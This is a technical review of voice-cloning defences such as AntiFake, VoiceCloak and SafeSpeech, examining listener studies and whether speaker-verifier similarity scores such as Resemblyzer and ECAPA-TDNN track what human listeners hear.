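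The inference is weaker for the first version of E2E-VGuard, since about half of listeners' answers still had the right words for its clones. The second version garbled the speech far more and did best with listeners, but its clones scored closer to the owner's voice on automated similarity than the first version's did, on all six cloning models that the team trained. On one of them, Llasa-1B, the average score was 0.44 for the second version and 0.16 for the first. We therefore can't judge whose voice people hear from how clearly they hear the words.

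The study contains a second set of listener data on AntiFake, collected by people who had no part in making it. The volunteers rated clones of unprotected speech 4.84 for quality and clones of AntiFake-protected speech only 2.06, although they could nearly always match the words. The latter clones don't seem to be the fluent speech in someone else's voice that Yu and colleagues wanted. However, the comparison isn't quite fair to AntiFake, because it was built for attackers who clone from a short sample, and here the attacker trained a model on protected speech.

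### Same person or different person?

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies how attackers can defeat protection, but participants in its listening test answered the question closest to a real deception. Twenty participants each heard 40 pairs of recordings, for a total of 800 judgements. Each pair contained a speaker's original speech and a clone. Participants said whether the two recordings came from the same speaker or different speakers, and whether they were certain or uncertain, so they could express doubt without giving a numerical rating.

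The clones came from unprotected recordings, protected recordings, and protected recordings after an attempt to remove the protection. The first group is a baseline that shows how often people accept a clone when there is no defence. The team drew the speech samples at random from a set that had produced clones good enough to pass at least one verifier, and randomly assigned each sample to one of three defences (AntiFake, Attack-VC or VoiceGuard) and to a cloning model.

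The clones sounded closer to the owner once protection had been removed, which implies that protection had taken away some of the likeness. The finding is valuable because Fan and colleagues hadn't designed any of the three defences. But they show the ratings for unprotected and protected clones only in a chart and give no percentages in the text. They therefore don't state how often listeners judged a protected clone to be the same speaker as the owner, which is the figure that would matter most to a potential victim, or how far that rate lies below the one for unprotected clones.

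The listener result for protected clones also pools defences and cloning models, so it mixes cases where the protection worked against automated verifiers with cases where it largely failed. Verifiers accepted at most 6% of the clones that four of the models made from recordings protected by AntiFake. They accepted between 33% and 46% of those made by OpenVoice and SeedVC, which use encoders that AntiFake doesn't attack. The 800 listener judgements were spread over at least three conditions, three defences and up to six models, which would leave too few per combination to separate the results reliably.

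### Claims about people without a test of clones

Some papers make claims about deceiving people without evidence from listeners who heard the clones. *RoVo* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that alters a compressed representation of the speech and then rebuilds the audio from it. A diagram of the method ends with a victim who is either deceived or not. But the reported defence success rates come from automated speaker verifiers, including a rate of 99.5% against YourTTS clones from Microsoft's verifier. According to the abstract, the user study concerned the naturalness and usability of the protected speech. The paper also contains mean opinion scores, which normally come from listeners, but Kim and colleagues calculated theirs with a neural network.

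*ClearMask* (2025) claims more directly in its abstract that its defence stops clones from deceiving human listeners as well as verifiers. The defence filters out certain frequencies and adds reverberation instead of noise. Whether listeners are deceived is the right outcome to report, but the abstract doesn't say how many listeners were tested or what share were deceived, so the claim can't be weighed against the other results.

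### What the tests support together

The four tests of clones differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Listeners | What they compared | Question | Main result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (AntiFake) | Not stated | Clone of a protected recording with the victim's own speech | How different are the speakers, from 1 to 5? | 4.85 and 4.88; 4.76 for clones that passed a verifier | Who the raters were; ratings of the same clones before protection |
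| Hu and colleagues (VoiceCloak) | 50 | VoiceCloak's clone with clones under four alternatives | Which has the more dissimilar timbre? Which is less natural? | 34–78% chose VoiceCloak on timbre, 54–86% on naturalness | Clones of unprotected recordings; whether any clone passed for the owner |
| Zhang and colleagues (E2E-VGuard) | 36 | Clones from unprotected speech and from speech under several defences | How good is the audio? Does it match the text? | Match in 51% or 8% of answers, against 100% without protection | Any question about the speaker's identity |
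| Fan and colleagues (De-AntiFake) | 20 | Speaker's own speech with clones made with and without protection | Same speaker or different, and how certain? | More likeness once protection had been removed | Percentages in the text; separate results for each defence |

Together, these studies make it likely that protective perturbations can change a clone in ways that people notice. AntiFake's ratings are the best evidence that they can also change who the speaker seems to be, and *De-AntiFake* points in the same direction. The other two studies mainly show damage to the speech, which may make a listener suspicious without making the voice sound like someone else's.

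None of the four papers reports in its text what share of people would accept a protected clone as the real speaker. Speakers need to know that share, and it can't be worked out from an average rating or a preference between two clones. An average dissimilarity of 4.85, for example, doesn't show that most people would reject the clone, because nobody has established how high a rating has to be before a person would do so.

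The number of clips is a bigger problem than the number of listeners. Zhang and colleagues report 108 answers per condition, but these come from only three clips. If one clip were unusually bad, it would affect a third of the answers, and adding listeners wouldn't fix that. Their margins of error don't measure how much the result would change with other sentences or speakers. A test meant to settle the question would need many more voices.

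The listeners were also almost certainly strangers to the speakers, at least in the studies of AntiFake, VoiceCloak and *De-AntiFake*, which took their voices from public speech collections. They could judge likeness only against a recording they had just heard. Deborah Del Mastro, by contrast, had known her daughter's voice for years when she heard what she took to be her daughter crying for help. A stranger and a mother may disagree about whether a clone sounds wrong.

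Most of these researchers were testing their own work. Three teams had a defence to promote, and Fan and colleagues had a method for removing protection, which looks more impressive if protected clones sound unlike the owner to begin with. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes the missing details more important, especially whether listeners knew which clones came from protected recordings. When Yu and colleagues had people rate clones repeatedly, late ratings sometimes contradicted those given under normal conditions, which they attributed to repeated listening. If so, a small panel that rates hundreds of clips may become less reliable as it goes on.

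## Do similarity scores predict what listeners hear?

In the AntiFake experiments, the verifier and listeners agreed closely, but mostly on clear successes and clear failures. Larger studies have compared similarity scores with perceived similarity for voices in general. Nearly all used ordinary recordings or clones of unprotected speech, so they show how the scores perform when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

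### 124,876 answers about who is speaking

For *VIPBench* (2026), Tang and Groh asked 1,290 listeners whether two recordings came from the same speaker, and collected 124,876 answers about 9,800 pairs. The voices belong to 100 public figures who speak American English. Tang and Groh sorted them into groups of five who share a gender, an age bracket and a regional or ethnic variety of English. When a pair contains two different people, both come from the same group, so listeners couldn't tell them apart just by gender or regional accent. The clones come from Sonic 3, a commercial system by Cartesia. Most pairs contain a morph, a synthetic voice that blends the clones of two speakers in varying proportions.

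| What listeners compared with a real recording of the speaker | Pairs | Same-speaker response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 100 | 0.91 |
| A different recording of the same speaker | 400 | 0.69 |
| A clone of the same speaker | 400 | 0.59 |
| A real recording of a different speaker | 400 | 0.26 |
| A clone of a different speaker | 400 | 0.27 |
| A morph of the speaker and someone else | 8,100 | 0.38 |

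Listeners failed to recognise the real person in 31% of their answers and attributed unprotected clones to someone else in 41%, a difference of only ten percentage points. A listening test of a defence therefore needs both baseline rates for comparison.

The average was 0.59, but some clones convinced every listener and others convinced none. Most listeners answered "different" for 26% of the clones, and listeners were evenly split on another 16%. A useful similarity score would show which clones convince listeners.

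### The noise ceiling

Most pairs in VIPBench have only about ten answers. If 60% of all listeners would accept a clone, a panel of ten could easily produce 40% or 80%. No software can predict that kind of accident, so Tang and Groh estimated how much of the variation is predictable. They split the listeners at random into two halves, calculated every pair's same-speaker response rate in each half, and correlated the two sets of rates. Half a panel gives noisier rates than a whole one, so they applied a standard correction:

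reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. The reliability was 0.705, which implies an r of about 0.54. About 70% of the variance in the observed rates therefore reflects real differences between pairs, and the rest is chance. Tang and Groh call the reliability the noise ceiling. Even a perfect predictor would correlate with the observed rates at only √0.705, or about 0.84.

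They then calculated similarity scores for every pair with eleven publicly available speech models. Scores from Resemblyzer, an open-source speaker encoder, had the highest correlation with the response rates, at 0.656. Squaring that gives 0.43, which is 61% of the 0.705 ceiling. This is the share of the predictable variance that the score explains, not the share of correct answers. The other five models trained to tell speakers apart had correlations between 0.597 and 0.646. Four models trained on unlabelled speech had correlations of around 0.46 to 0.51, and Whisper, a speech-recognition model, had the lowest, at 0.226.

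Tang and Groh also compared the models with individual listeners. With a cutoff chosen using listeners' answers about other speakers, Resemblyzer's score matched the majority answer on 79% of the pairs that had one. The average listener matched the majority of the other listeners 73% of the time, and Resemblyzer did better than 72% of listeners. The comparison slightly favours the software, because the listeners had no such calibration and some were consistently more willing than others to answer "same". Still, the score is probably a better guide to majority opinion than a randomly chosen listener.

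Resemblyzer is a rather poor verifier, with an equal error rate (EER) of 12% on real recordings. Four other verifiers had EERs below 2% but predicted listeners' judgements no better. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) likewise reports a rank correlation of only 0.07 between EER and agreement with listeners. Researchers who choose the verifier with the lowest EER may therefore approximate a bank's system well without predicting human judgements any better.

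### Real voices and synthetic ones

A score of 0.7 should ideally mean the same thing for a clone as for a real recording. To test this, Tang and Groh fitted a straight line that predicts from the score how often listeners answer "same speaker", using only the 900 pairs of real recordings. They then applied the line to the 8,900 pairs with a synthetic voice. For synthetic voices with high scores, the line predicted more "same" answers than listeners gave.

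The published slopes for Resemblyzer imply that a rise of 0.1 in the similarity score went with about 25 more "same" answers in a hundred for real recordings, but only about 19 more for synthetic voices. The line fitted to real recordings was 1.29 times as steep as the one for synthetic voices, and it was also steeper with each of the other ten models.

This matters for defence success rates because researchers usually set a verifier's threshold on real speech, so the verifier may accept clones that many listeners would attribute to someone else even without protection. If protection then makes the verifier reject those clones, each one counts as a full success, although the benefit to people is smaller than the count suggests.

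The size of the effect is uncertain. About 91% of the synthetic pairs are morphs, which are in-between voices by design, and all the synthetic speech comes from one company's system. Tang and Groh ran a follow-up with a second system, CosyVoice 2, and 152 new listeners. The line for real recordings was again steeper for all six speaker-trained models, by a factor of 1.40 to 1.98. But the follow-up had only 60 pairs, and every model's margin of error included no difference.

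### Why the choice of pairs changes the answer

The correlation also depends heavily on which pairs go into it. These are some of Tang and Groh's results for Resemblyzer and for ECAPA-TDNN, the verifier in several of the defence papers:

| Pairs | Resemblyzer | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,800 | 0.656 | 0.646 |
| Real recordings only, same and different speakers | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| Clones compared with their own source speaker | 0.513 | 0.453 |
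| Real recordings of different speakers | 0.520 | 0.365 |
| Clones compared with a different speaker | 0.463 | 0.306 |

The value in the second row is high largely because the set mixes same-speaker pairs with different-speaker pairs. Software and listeners can agree well on that set just by distinguishing the two kinds of pair, which differ greatly. Similarly, height predicts weight very well in a group of toddlers and adults, but less well among the adults alone.

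The third row is the closest to what a defence researcher needs, because it shows whether the score separates convincing clones from unconvincing ones. Listener noise limits the correlation for these pairs to about 0.76, which explains part of the drop. After allowing for that limit, Resemblyzer explains about 45% of the predictable variance and ECAPA-TDNN about 35%. Both scores are informative, but neither is accurate enough to determine whether people would accept a particular clone.

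Predicting listeners' similarity ratings is harder when every pair contains two different speakers. In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) compared 43 speech and audio models with listeners' ratings of such pairs. The speakers were 100 Japanese men and women and 52 women from the VCTK corpus, and both speakers in each pair were of the same gender. Agreement was partial and varied widely between models and between layers of the same model. WavLM, which learns from unlabelled speech, did well at most layers, while the speech generator Qwen3-TTS did worse. Few of the 43 models are speaker verifiers, so the study is only indirect evidence about the scores in defence papers.

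An older study with similarly restricted pairs also found some agreement. In *Exploring the relationship between voice similarity estimates by listeners* (Gerlach, McDougall and colleagues, 2020), 106 people rated pairs of voices from ten speakers of Standard Southern British English. Their ratings correlated positively with scores from an automatic speaker-recognition system, more strongly for English listeners than for German ones. The system predates the neural embeddings now in use, and ten speakers make only 45 pairs, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It does suggest that the same scores can match one group's judgements better than another's.

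*A comparison of voice similarity* (Liu, Babel and Zhu, 2024) reports the most negative result. It compared seven verifiers with two groups of listeners. One group of 530 people judged whether two clips, each one or two seconds long, came from the same speaker. Another 64 people rated how alike two voices sounded. The comparison with the verifiers used the English speech of female Cantonese-English bilinguals. Across all pairs, voices with higher similarity scores also sounded more alike to listeners. But this relationship disappeared when the researchers controlled for the pair of talkers, which leaves only the variation within each pair. They conclude that verifiers and listeners agree about large differences between voices but not about small ones.

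The conclusion may be right, but the test was weak. Liu and colleagues seem to have scored only one short clip and one longer clip per talker, so the score could hardly vary within a pair. In the same-or-different task, listeners also heard many clips that the software never scored. A correlation would therefore have been hard to find even if the verifiers were sensitive to the same details as people. The VIPBench figures for clones and their sources are better evidence, and they suggest moderate agreement between the scores and listeners.

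### Single recordings and whole systems

Similarity scores appear to agree with listeners much more closely when both are averaged by system. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 listeners rated 4,000 speech samples from 24 systems and the original recordings. They scored each sample from 1 to 5 on whether it had the same speaker as a reference recording. The correlation between these ratings and ECAPA-TDNN's similarity score was 0.39 for single samples and 0.86 for system averages.

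Both figures come from the same ratings. Each sample had about five ratings, so chance can strongly affect its result. A system's average covers up to 160 samples, so most of the random variation from listeners, speakers and sentences cancels out. Nine of the 24 systems only compress a recording and rebuild it, without cloning a voice. The published averages for the other 15 still give a high correlation of 0.88.

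Researchers who want to know whether one defence lowers perceived similarity more than another are comparing averages, so 0.86 is encouraging for them. The 0.39 figure is more relevant to whether a particular clone will deceive people.

Average similarity scores can still mislead when they are close. In the same data, the cloning system XTTS has a slightly higher similarity score than VoiceStar, 0.609 against 0.597, but listeners rated VoiceStar much higher, with an average of 4.40 against 3.69 on a five-point scale.

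Das, Kinnunen and colleagues (2020), in *Predictions of Subjective Ratings and Spoofing Assessments of Voice Conversion Challenge 2020*, had already found that averages agree well, with high correlations between verifier scores and listeners' judgements of whole systems. They also found that acceptance rates can't separate good systems from very good ones when most are close to 100%. In the easier of two tasks, their verifier accepted more than 90% of the converted speech from 20 of the 31 systems. Defence success rates have the same problem when most acceptance rates are close to 0%.

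Later results vary with the kind of speech. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) recruited 200 people to rate 20 cloning systems, then compared the ranking from listeners' similarity ratings with the rankings from three speaker-embedding models. The rank correlations were 0.47 to 0.56 for clean audiobook speech, 0.72 to 0.82 for noisier audiobook recordings, and in between for recordings from YouTube and of children. With only 20 systems, a measured correlation of 0.5 is consistent with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the differences between kinds of speech may be partly chance. The systems were also released between 2022 and 2024 and are no longer current.

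### Different scorers and different voices

When only a few systems are compared, the results can depend on which embedding model scores them. Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025) built three versions of a Czech voice-cloning system that differed only in their speaker encoder (*An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*). Twenty-three listeners rated clones of 24 speakers for similarity on a scale of 0 to 100. The clones averaged 47 with the H/ASP encoder, 43 with ECAPA-TDNN and 41 with x-vector.

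The team then measured the clones with four embedding models. On average, three of them ranked the versions in the same order as the listeners, though the differences were small for one of these, Resemblyzer. The fourth, x-vector, ranked the ECAPA-TDNN version first. It also scored the clones, on average, as less similar to their target speaker than real recordings of other people, which would make every version a failure. When Kunešová and colleagues pooled the four models, the order matched the listeners' again. This supports using several models, although the test was small, with only three versions of one system.

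The range of voices matters too. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Francis, Netzorg and colleagues, 2026) tested six cloning systems on gender-expansive people, its term for people who identify as not cisgender, and on a comparison group that the researchers assumed was mostly cisgender. Sixteen listeners rated the clones for similarity, and three embedding models scored them.

For the gender-expansive voices, ECAPA-TDNN ranked the six systems almost exactly as the listeners did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 calculated from the published averages. For the comparison group, the correlation is only 0.31, mainly because of LinaSpeech, a small cloning system. All three embedding models ranked it last for that group, but listeners ranked it third, ahead of CosyVoice 2, which the embedding models ranked first or close to it.

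The embedding models also gave conflicting results on whether a system called Zonos worked better for one group of speakers. It did better on the gender-expansive voices by ECAPA-TDNN's scores and on the comparison group by TitaNet's. Neither the third model's scores nor the listeners' judgements showed a significant difference.

The listeners heard only four speakers from each group, whereas the embedding models scored clones of 14, so one unusual voice could change the human ranking. Still, the results suggest that a correlation established on one set of voices may not hold for another. Tang and Groh found a similar pattern on a larger scale, with every model's correlation with listeners differing by 0.11 to 0.17 between the best and worst of their five regional and ethnic groups.

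### Training software on listeners' ratings

Verifiers learn from labels of who was speaking, so they are unlikely to match what listeners hear perfectly. Some researchers have trained software on listeners' ratings instead.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity*, Deja, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) used 730,308 ratings from past evaluations at Amazon, covering 354 speech systems and 13 target voices. The best ordinary embedding distance correlated with the average ratings with a magnitude of 0.63. A small neural network trained on the embeddings to predict the ratings raised this to 0.78.

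Deja and colleagues' upper bound of 0.84 is too low, which makes their network's correlation of 0.78 look closer to the limit than it is. They used the uncorrected correlation between two halves of the panel as the bound. The same method would give VIPBench a bound of 0.54, which Resemblyzer has already exceeded. With Tang and Groh's correction, the bound for Deja and colleagues rises to about 0.96, and their network explains roughly two thirds of the predictable variance. The training data also included the test speakers, so the network might do worse on new voices.

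*VoxSim* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addressed the shortage of speakers with a public dataset of 69,409 ratings for 41,578 pairs of recordings. Its 1,251 speakers come from the VoxCeleb interviews, and all the speech is real. Twelve people rated the pairs from 1 (definitely different speakers) to 6 (definitely the same speaker).

An ordinary ECAPA-TDNN had a correlation of 0.768 with listeners' ratings, and training it on part of the dataset raised this to 0.829 for new speakers. The 0.768 is probably too high because of how the ratings were collected. When a rater's answers differed too much from the speakers' true identities, Ahn and colleagues gave feedback and asked the rater to assess again. They also removed pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. Both steps would have brought the ratings closer to the identity labels that verifiers learn from.

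The advantage shrank on synthetic speech. Ahn and colleagues also tested the models on output from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, in which systems converted one person's speech into another's voice. The ordinary ECAPA-TDNN scored only 0.512, and the version trained on VoxSim scored 0.562. Adding ratings from the challenge itself raised that to 0.605. Ratings of real speech evidently help a little, but software that judges clones also needs ratings of clones. Defence researchers would presumably need ratings of clones made from protected recordings, and none of these datasets contains any.

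### The case for a rough proxy

Despite these limits, the similarity score is reasonable for a first comparison. A researcher listening alone to a few clones would probably match majority opinion less often than Resemblyzer does. *S2SCORE* (2026), a measure for systems that translate speech while keeping the speaker's voice, was trained to imitate a verifier's speaker similarity scores, yet it reached rank correlations of 0.857 to 0.870 with human similarity ratings.

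The score is most reliable when differences are large and scores are averaged over many speakers. If protection lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.20, listeners will probably notice a change in the voice too. If two defences differ by only 0.03, the score doesn't help much in choosing between them. Even larger differences don't always match what listeners hear. In Francis and colleagues' comparison group, ECAPA-TDNN scored Zonos 0.17 higher than LinaSpeech, yet listeners found LinaSpeech's clones more like the speakers.

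Resemblyzer matched listeners best in VIPBench, but it isn't an independent measure for clones of AntiFake-protected speech. It was trained with GE2E, and one of the four encoders that AntiFake attacks is a GE2E encoder. A more independent verifier may match listeners less closely.

All these correlations come from voices that differ for ordinary reasons, such as the speaker, the recording or the quality of the cloning system. A protective perturbation may change a voice's embedding much more than it changes how the voice sounds to people. Resemblyzer explains 45% of the predictable variance among unprotected clones, so it probably explains less among protected ones.

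## Why do machine scores and listeners disagree?

Machine scores and listeners disagree partly because of how engineers train verifiers and partly because of what a speaker embedding contains. Experiments support both explanations fairly well. A defence may add to the disagreement by damaging the clone, because damage can lower the score whether or not the voice has changed. This explanation rests mostly on reasoning so far.

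### Separating speakers and grading likeness

Speaker verifiers are trained on labels that identify each speaker but don't record how alike two speakers sound. Two sisters whose relatives mix them up on the phone are labelled as different people, just as a man and a small girl are, so training doesn't directly reward the network for placing the sisters closer together. But a clone usually sounds somewhat like its target, so judging it means deciding how close the resemblance is.

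In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues tested whether better verifiers are also better at this graded judgement. They trained five network set-ups with each of seven losses (a loss is the quantity that training minimises), which gave 35 conditions. They then correlated each network's similarity scores with listeners' ratings of 16,905 VoxSim pairs, each with two different speakers. Across all 35 conditions, the rank correlation between EER and agreement with listeners was near zero, at +0.07. Within single set-ups it ranged from −0.68 to +0.61, but none of these values was distinguishable from zero.

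A different property predicted agreement far better. Effective dimensionality measures over how many directions a network spreads its speakers. Chen and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each of the 1,251 VoxSim speakers and calculated how much these averages vary along each of K perpendicular directions, where K is the length of the embedding. If λ₁ is the variance along the first direction, λ₂ along the second and so on, then

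d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

Suppose three directions have a total variance of 6. If the variances are 2, 2 and 2, the effective dimensionality is 36/12, or 3. If they are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18, or 2. If all the variance lies in one direction, it is 36/36, or 1.

The rank correlation between effective dimensionality and agreement with listeners was −0.95, so networks that used fewer directions matched people better. Chen and colleagues point to earlier research in which a few dimensions were enough to describe how people judge voice similarity. Geometry may be another reason. When similarity is measured relative to the average voice, the score for two unrelated speakers typically has a magnitude of roughly 1/√d_eff. At an effective dimensionality of 75, that is only about 0.12, so nearly all strangers are about equally unlike one another. Differences between recordings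 can then easily hide any finer differences in likeness.

The clearest comparison uses ECAPA-TDNN trained with two different losses. AAM-Softmax gives every training speaker a reference point and requires each recording to lie closer to its own speaker's point than to any other, by a set margin. Angular Prototypical compares recordings with one another instead. Both versions had an EER of 1.47%, so they verified speakers equally well by that measure. Agreement with listeners was 0.111 for AAM-Softmax and 0.406 for Angular Prototypical, and effective dimensionality was 74.5 and 33.0 respectively. A defence paper that gives only its verifier's name and EER therefore omits how the verifier was trained, which matters most for predicting listeners' judgements.

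Each pair had only about two ratings, which lowers all these correlations. But noisy ratings can't be the main reason for a value as low as 0.111, because another network reached 0.738 on the same pairs. Chen and colleagues produced it by forcing ECAPA-TDNN to summarise a speaker in fewer numbers, using AM-Softmax, a close relative of AAM-Softmax:

| Numbers in the embedding | Effective dimensionality | Agreement with listeners | EER |
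|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 101.6 | 0.079 | 1.6% |
| 192 (the usual size) | 98.3 | 0.080 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 23.9 | 0.252 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.501 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.738 | 20.5% |

The last network is too inaccurate for a bank to use, since it makes the wrong decision about one time in five. But people do about as badly. VoxSim reports a human error rate of 17.7% on its recordings. A network may have to make similar mistakes to grade voices the way people do.

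The 0.738 calls for some caution because a space with an effective dimensionality of 1.5 can represent little more than one contrast between voices, probably the one between men and women. If many of the pairs mix genders, the network could match the ratings quite well without usefully grading likeness. Repeating the test with only same-gender pairs would show how much of the improvement remains. This objection applies less to the comparison at equal EER, because both of those networks still distinguish individual speakers very well.

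The decision to leave out same-speaker pairs also matters. Chen and colleagues calculated that when they put VoxSim's 10,792 same-speaker pairs back in, a rule that gives each of them a 1 and every other pair a 0 has a rank correlation of 0.715 with listeners' ratings. The rule seems to agree well with people, even though it uses no audio and can't rank any two pairs of the same kind. A verifier that is good at telling whether two recordings share a speaker comes close to applying this rule, so it gets most of the same correlation.

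### What an embedding leaves out

People recognise a voice partly by its pitch range and timbre, which depend on the speaker's anatomy, and partly by habits such as rhythm, accent and where the speaker pauses. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) examined which of these traits seven common embedding models capture. They measured features of each recording, such as average pitch and syllables per minute, then tested whether a linear model could predict each feature from the embedding alone, which would show that the embedding contains that information.

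Average pitch and several measures of voice quality were easy to predict, but speaking rate, the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches, and the variation in pitch and loudness were not. X-Vector, an older model, captured more of these dynamic features than newer models that are better at verifying speakers, which again suggests that verification and likeness are separate goals.

In an earlier experiment, Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition*, cut speech into very short frames and shuffled them, which destroys rhythm and intonation but keeps the sound of each moment. Networks trained and tested on shuffled speech did about as well as those given the original order. With shuffling, the EER fell from 6.4% to 5.8% for one architecture, stayed at 3.5% for another and rose from 5.0% to 5.8% for a third. These networks received only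 one second of speech at a time, which leaves little rhythm to learn, so the result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, but it is fairly convincing together with the predictions from whole recordings.

Accent may be another trait that affects listeners' judgements more than it affects embeddings. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Sixty-seven listeners found that clones of accented speakers resembled the originals less than clones of standard speakers did. They also found clones easier to understand than the original recordings, especially for accented speakers. The systems probably weakened the accents, which would make the speech clearer and the speakers less recognisable.

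Whether the embeddings missed this depends on how the distance is calculated. The plain distance between original and clone was larger for accented speakers in all five embedding models, and clearly larger in three. With ECAPA-TDNN, it was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416 for standard speakers. But recordings of the same accented speaker also differed more from each other than recordings of the same standard speaker did. When Yang and colleagues subtracted that variation, the gap between the two groups disappeared in every model. Defence papers normally use the plain score, which agreed in direction with the listeners here, but perhaps only because accented speakers' recordings vary more. The two groups also came from different collections of recordings, so accent may not be the only difference between them.

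Embeddings also capture more than the speaker's voice. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that x-vectors retain information about the words spoken, the transmission channel and the length of the recording. To measure the effect on similarity scores, Carbonneau and colleagues split one speaker's recordings into two groups and calculated the EER for telling the groups apart. Since both groups have the same voice, the EER should be 50%, the level expected by chance. A lower EER means that the model treats some irrelevant difference between the recordings as a difference between speakers.

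| Difference between the two groups | ECAPA-TDNN | X-Vector | GE2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Short recordings against long ones | 34% | 30% | 34% |
| Faint white noise in one group | 34% | 21% | 15% |
| White noise as strong as the speech | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| A filter that changes the tonal balance | 38% | 28% | 1% |
| The same filter, then corrected | 50% | 49% | 50% |

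"Faint" here means the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. The filter works much like a tone control, and Carbonneau and colleagues say it does not change the identity that people hear. Yet the GE2E model separated filtered from unfiltered recordings of the same person almost perfectly.

That GE2E model is Resemblyzer, whose scores matched listeners best in the study by Tang and Groh. That result came from a single cloning system whose output sounded fairly uniform. If a defence makes clones duller or noisier, Resemblyzer may score them as a different speaker even though people still hear the original speaker, as if recorded on a worse microphone.

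Some of these errors are easy to avoid. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the clones speak the same sentences as the genuine recordings so that durations match, measuring the noise in both sets of recordings, and correcting the tonal balance before scoring. The last row of the table shows that the tonal correction works, at least for a simple filter.

For rhythm they propose a separate measure, Unit Duration Distribution Distance (U3D). It works as follows:

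1. A speech model divides the recordings into short units of sound, and software groups the units into broad classes that resemble vowels, stops, silences and so on. No transcript is necessary.
2. The software records how long each stretch of a given class lasts, for the genuine speech and for the clone.
3. For each class, it calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of durations, which is the average amount by which the durations in one set would have to change to match the other. If three vowels last 80, 100 and 120 milliseconds in one set and 100, 120 and 140 in the other, the distance is 20.
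4. The average over the classes gives a single figure.

The average U3D distance between two sets of recordings from one person was 2.2. It was 18.4 between each speaker and the person with the most similar syllable rate, and 21.5 between random pairs, so the measure can distinguish people who talk at similar speeds. Silences account for about two thirds of the 18.4, but without them the distance between such speakers is still more than five times the distance within one speaker. U3D has not been tested against listeners, who may ignore many of the timing differences it detects. For now, it is useful alongside a similarity score but can't be relied on to predict what people will notice.

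Similarity scores of this kind mislead about emotion as well as identity. In *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that similarity between emotion embeddings depends more on whether the speaker and words match than on whether the emotion does.

### From the perturbation to the score

A defence adds complications of its own. In a cloning system with a separate encoder, a perturbation affects the similarity score in three steps:

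1. e = g(x + δ). The encoder g turns the protected recording into an embedding e.
2. y = G(t, e). The synthesiser G combines e with a text t and produces the clone y.
3. s = cos(V(r), V(y)). The verifier's network V computes embeddings of a genuine recording r and of the clone, and s is their similarity score.

*Silence-the-Mimic* defines the goal as the lowest possible s, but its software works only on the first step, because optimising through the whole chain would be inefficient, and often infeasible for cloning systems that generate speech piece by piece. The software pulls e towards the embedding of another real speaker, the fifth most distant in a bank of 100. The effect of this shift on the clone then depends on the synthesiser, and the verifier checks only whether the clone still matches the owner.

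Only e passes from the first step to the second, so the clone is new audio that doesn't contain the perturbation itself. In the score's favour, a lower score than an unprotected clone's therefore reflects a change in the sound of the speech produced. (Systems that use the recording itself as a voice prompt are different, because they may copy some of its noise.) But the change need not be in the voice. An embedding unlike any used to train the synthesiser could produce buzzing, a muffled tone or slurred sounds, and the verifier's network responds to those too.

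A simple calculation shows how this could turn acceptance into rejection. Suppose that an undamaged clone scores 0.60, and that artefacts add a component to its embedding at right angles to both the clone's original embedding and the owner's. If the added component is r times as long as the original embedding, the score becomes

s = 0.60 / √(1 + r²)

With r = 1 the score is 0.42. The part of the embedding that represents the speaker is unchanged, but the clone would now fail at a threshold of 0.46 while still passing at 0.25. Real networks don't separate voice from damage this cleanly, so this example illustrates the mechanism without estimating its size.

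No experiment has isolated the effect in clones of protected speech. The nearest is a test in which Hu and colleagues switched on the parts of VoiceCloak separately. Two parts are meant only to spoil the sound. One makes the diffusion model overcorrect as it removes noise, and the other pushes the model's internal features towards those produced by pure noise. Together they lowered the verifier's acceptance rate from 45.0% to 23.6% and predicted quality from 3.09 to 2.10 out of 5. Used alone, the part that shifts the speaker representation lowered acceptance from 46.8% to 8.6%, but predicted quality only from 3.66 to 3.57.

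A verifier can thus reject clones after an attack on the voice or on the sound quality, and the rejection rate doesn't distinguish between them. The experiment doesn't prove this, because features that carry sound quality probably also carry some of the voice, so the quality attack may have changed both. Checking this would require a listening test, which the experiment didn't include.

SafeSpeech is a more extreme case. Its main objective, as Zhang and colleagues define it, has no term for the speaker. The software adjusts the perturbation so that a model can learn little from the recording and its output moves closer to random noise. In the experiment where average similarity fell from 0.604 to 0.204, a speech recogniser's word error rate on the clones rose from 24% to nearly 100%. The defence works, but the low similarity score is very weak evidence about whose voice the clones have.

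Ordinary noise has a similar but milder effect. When Hu and colleagues added random noise to the LibriTTS recordings before cloning, acceptance fell from 76% to 55%, although the noise wasn't aimed at any feature of the voice. In *RVCBench*, speaker similarity fell for every cloning model tested as background speech in the sample got louder. Some of this is surely a real loss of likeness, because a poor sample gives the encoder less to copy. The rest may occur because poor recording quality itself lowers the verifier's score.

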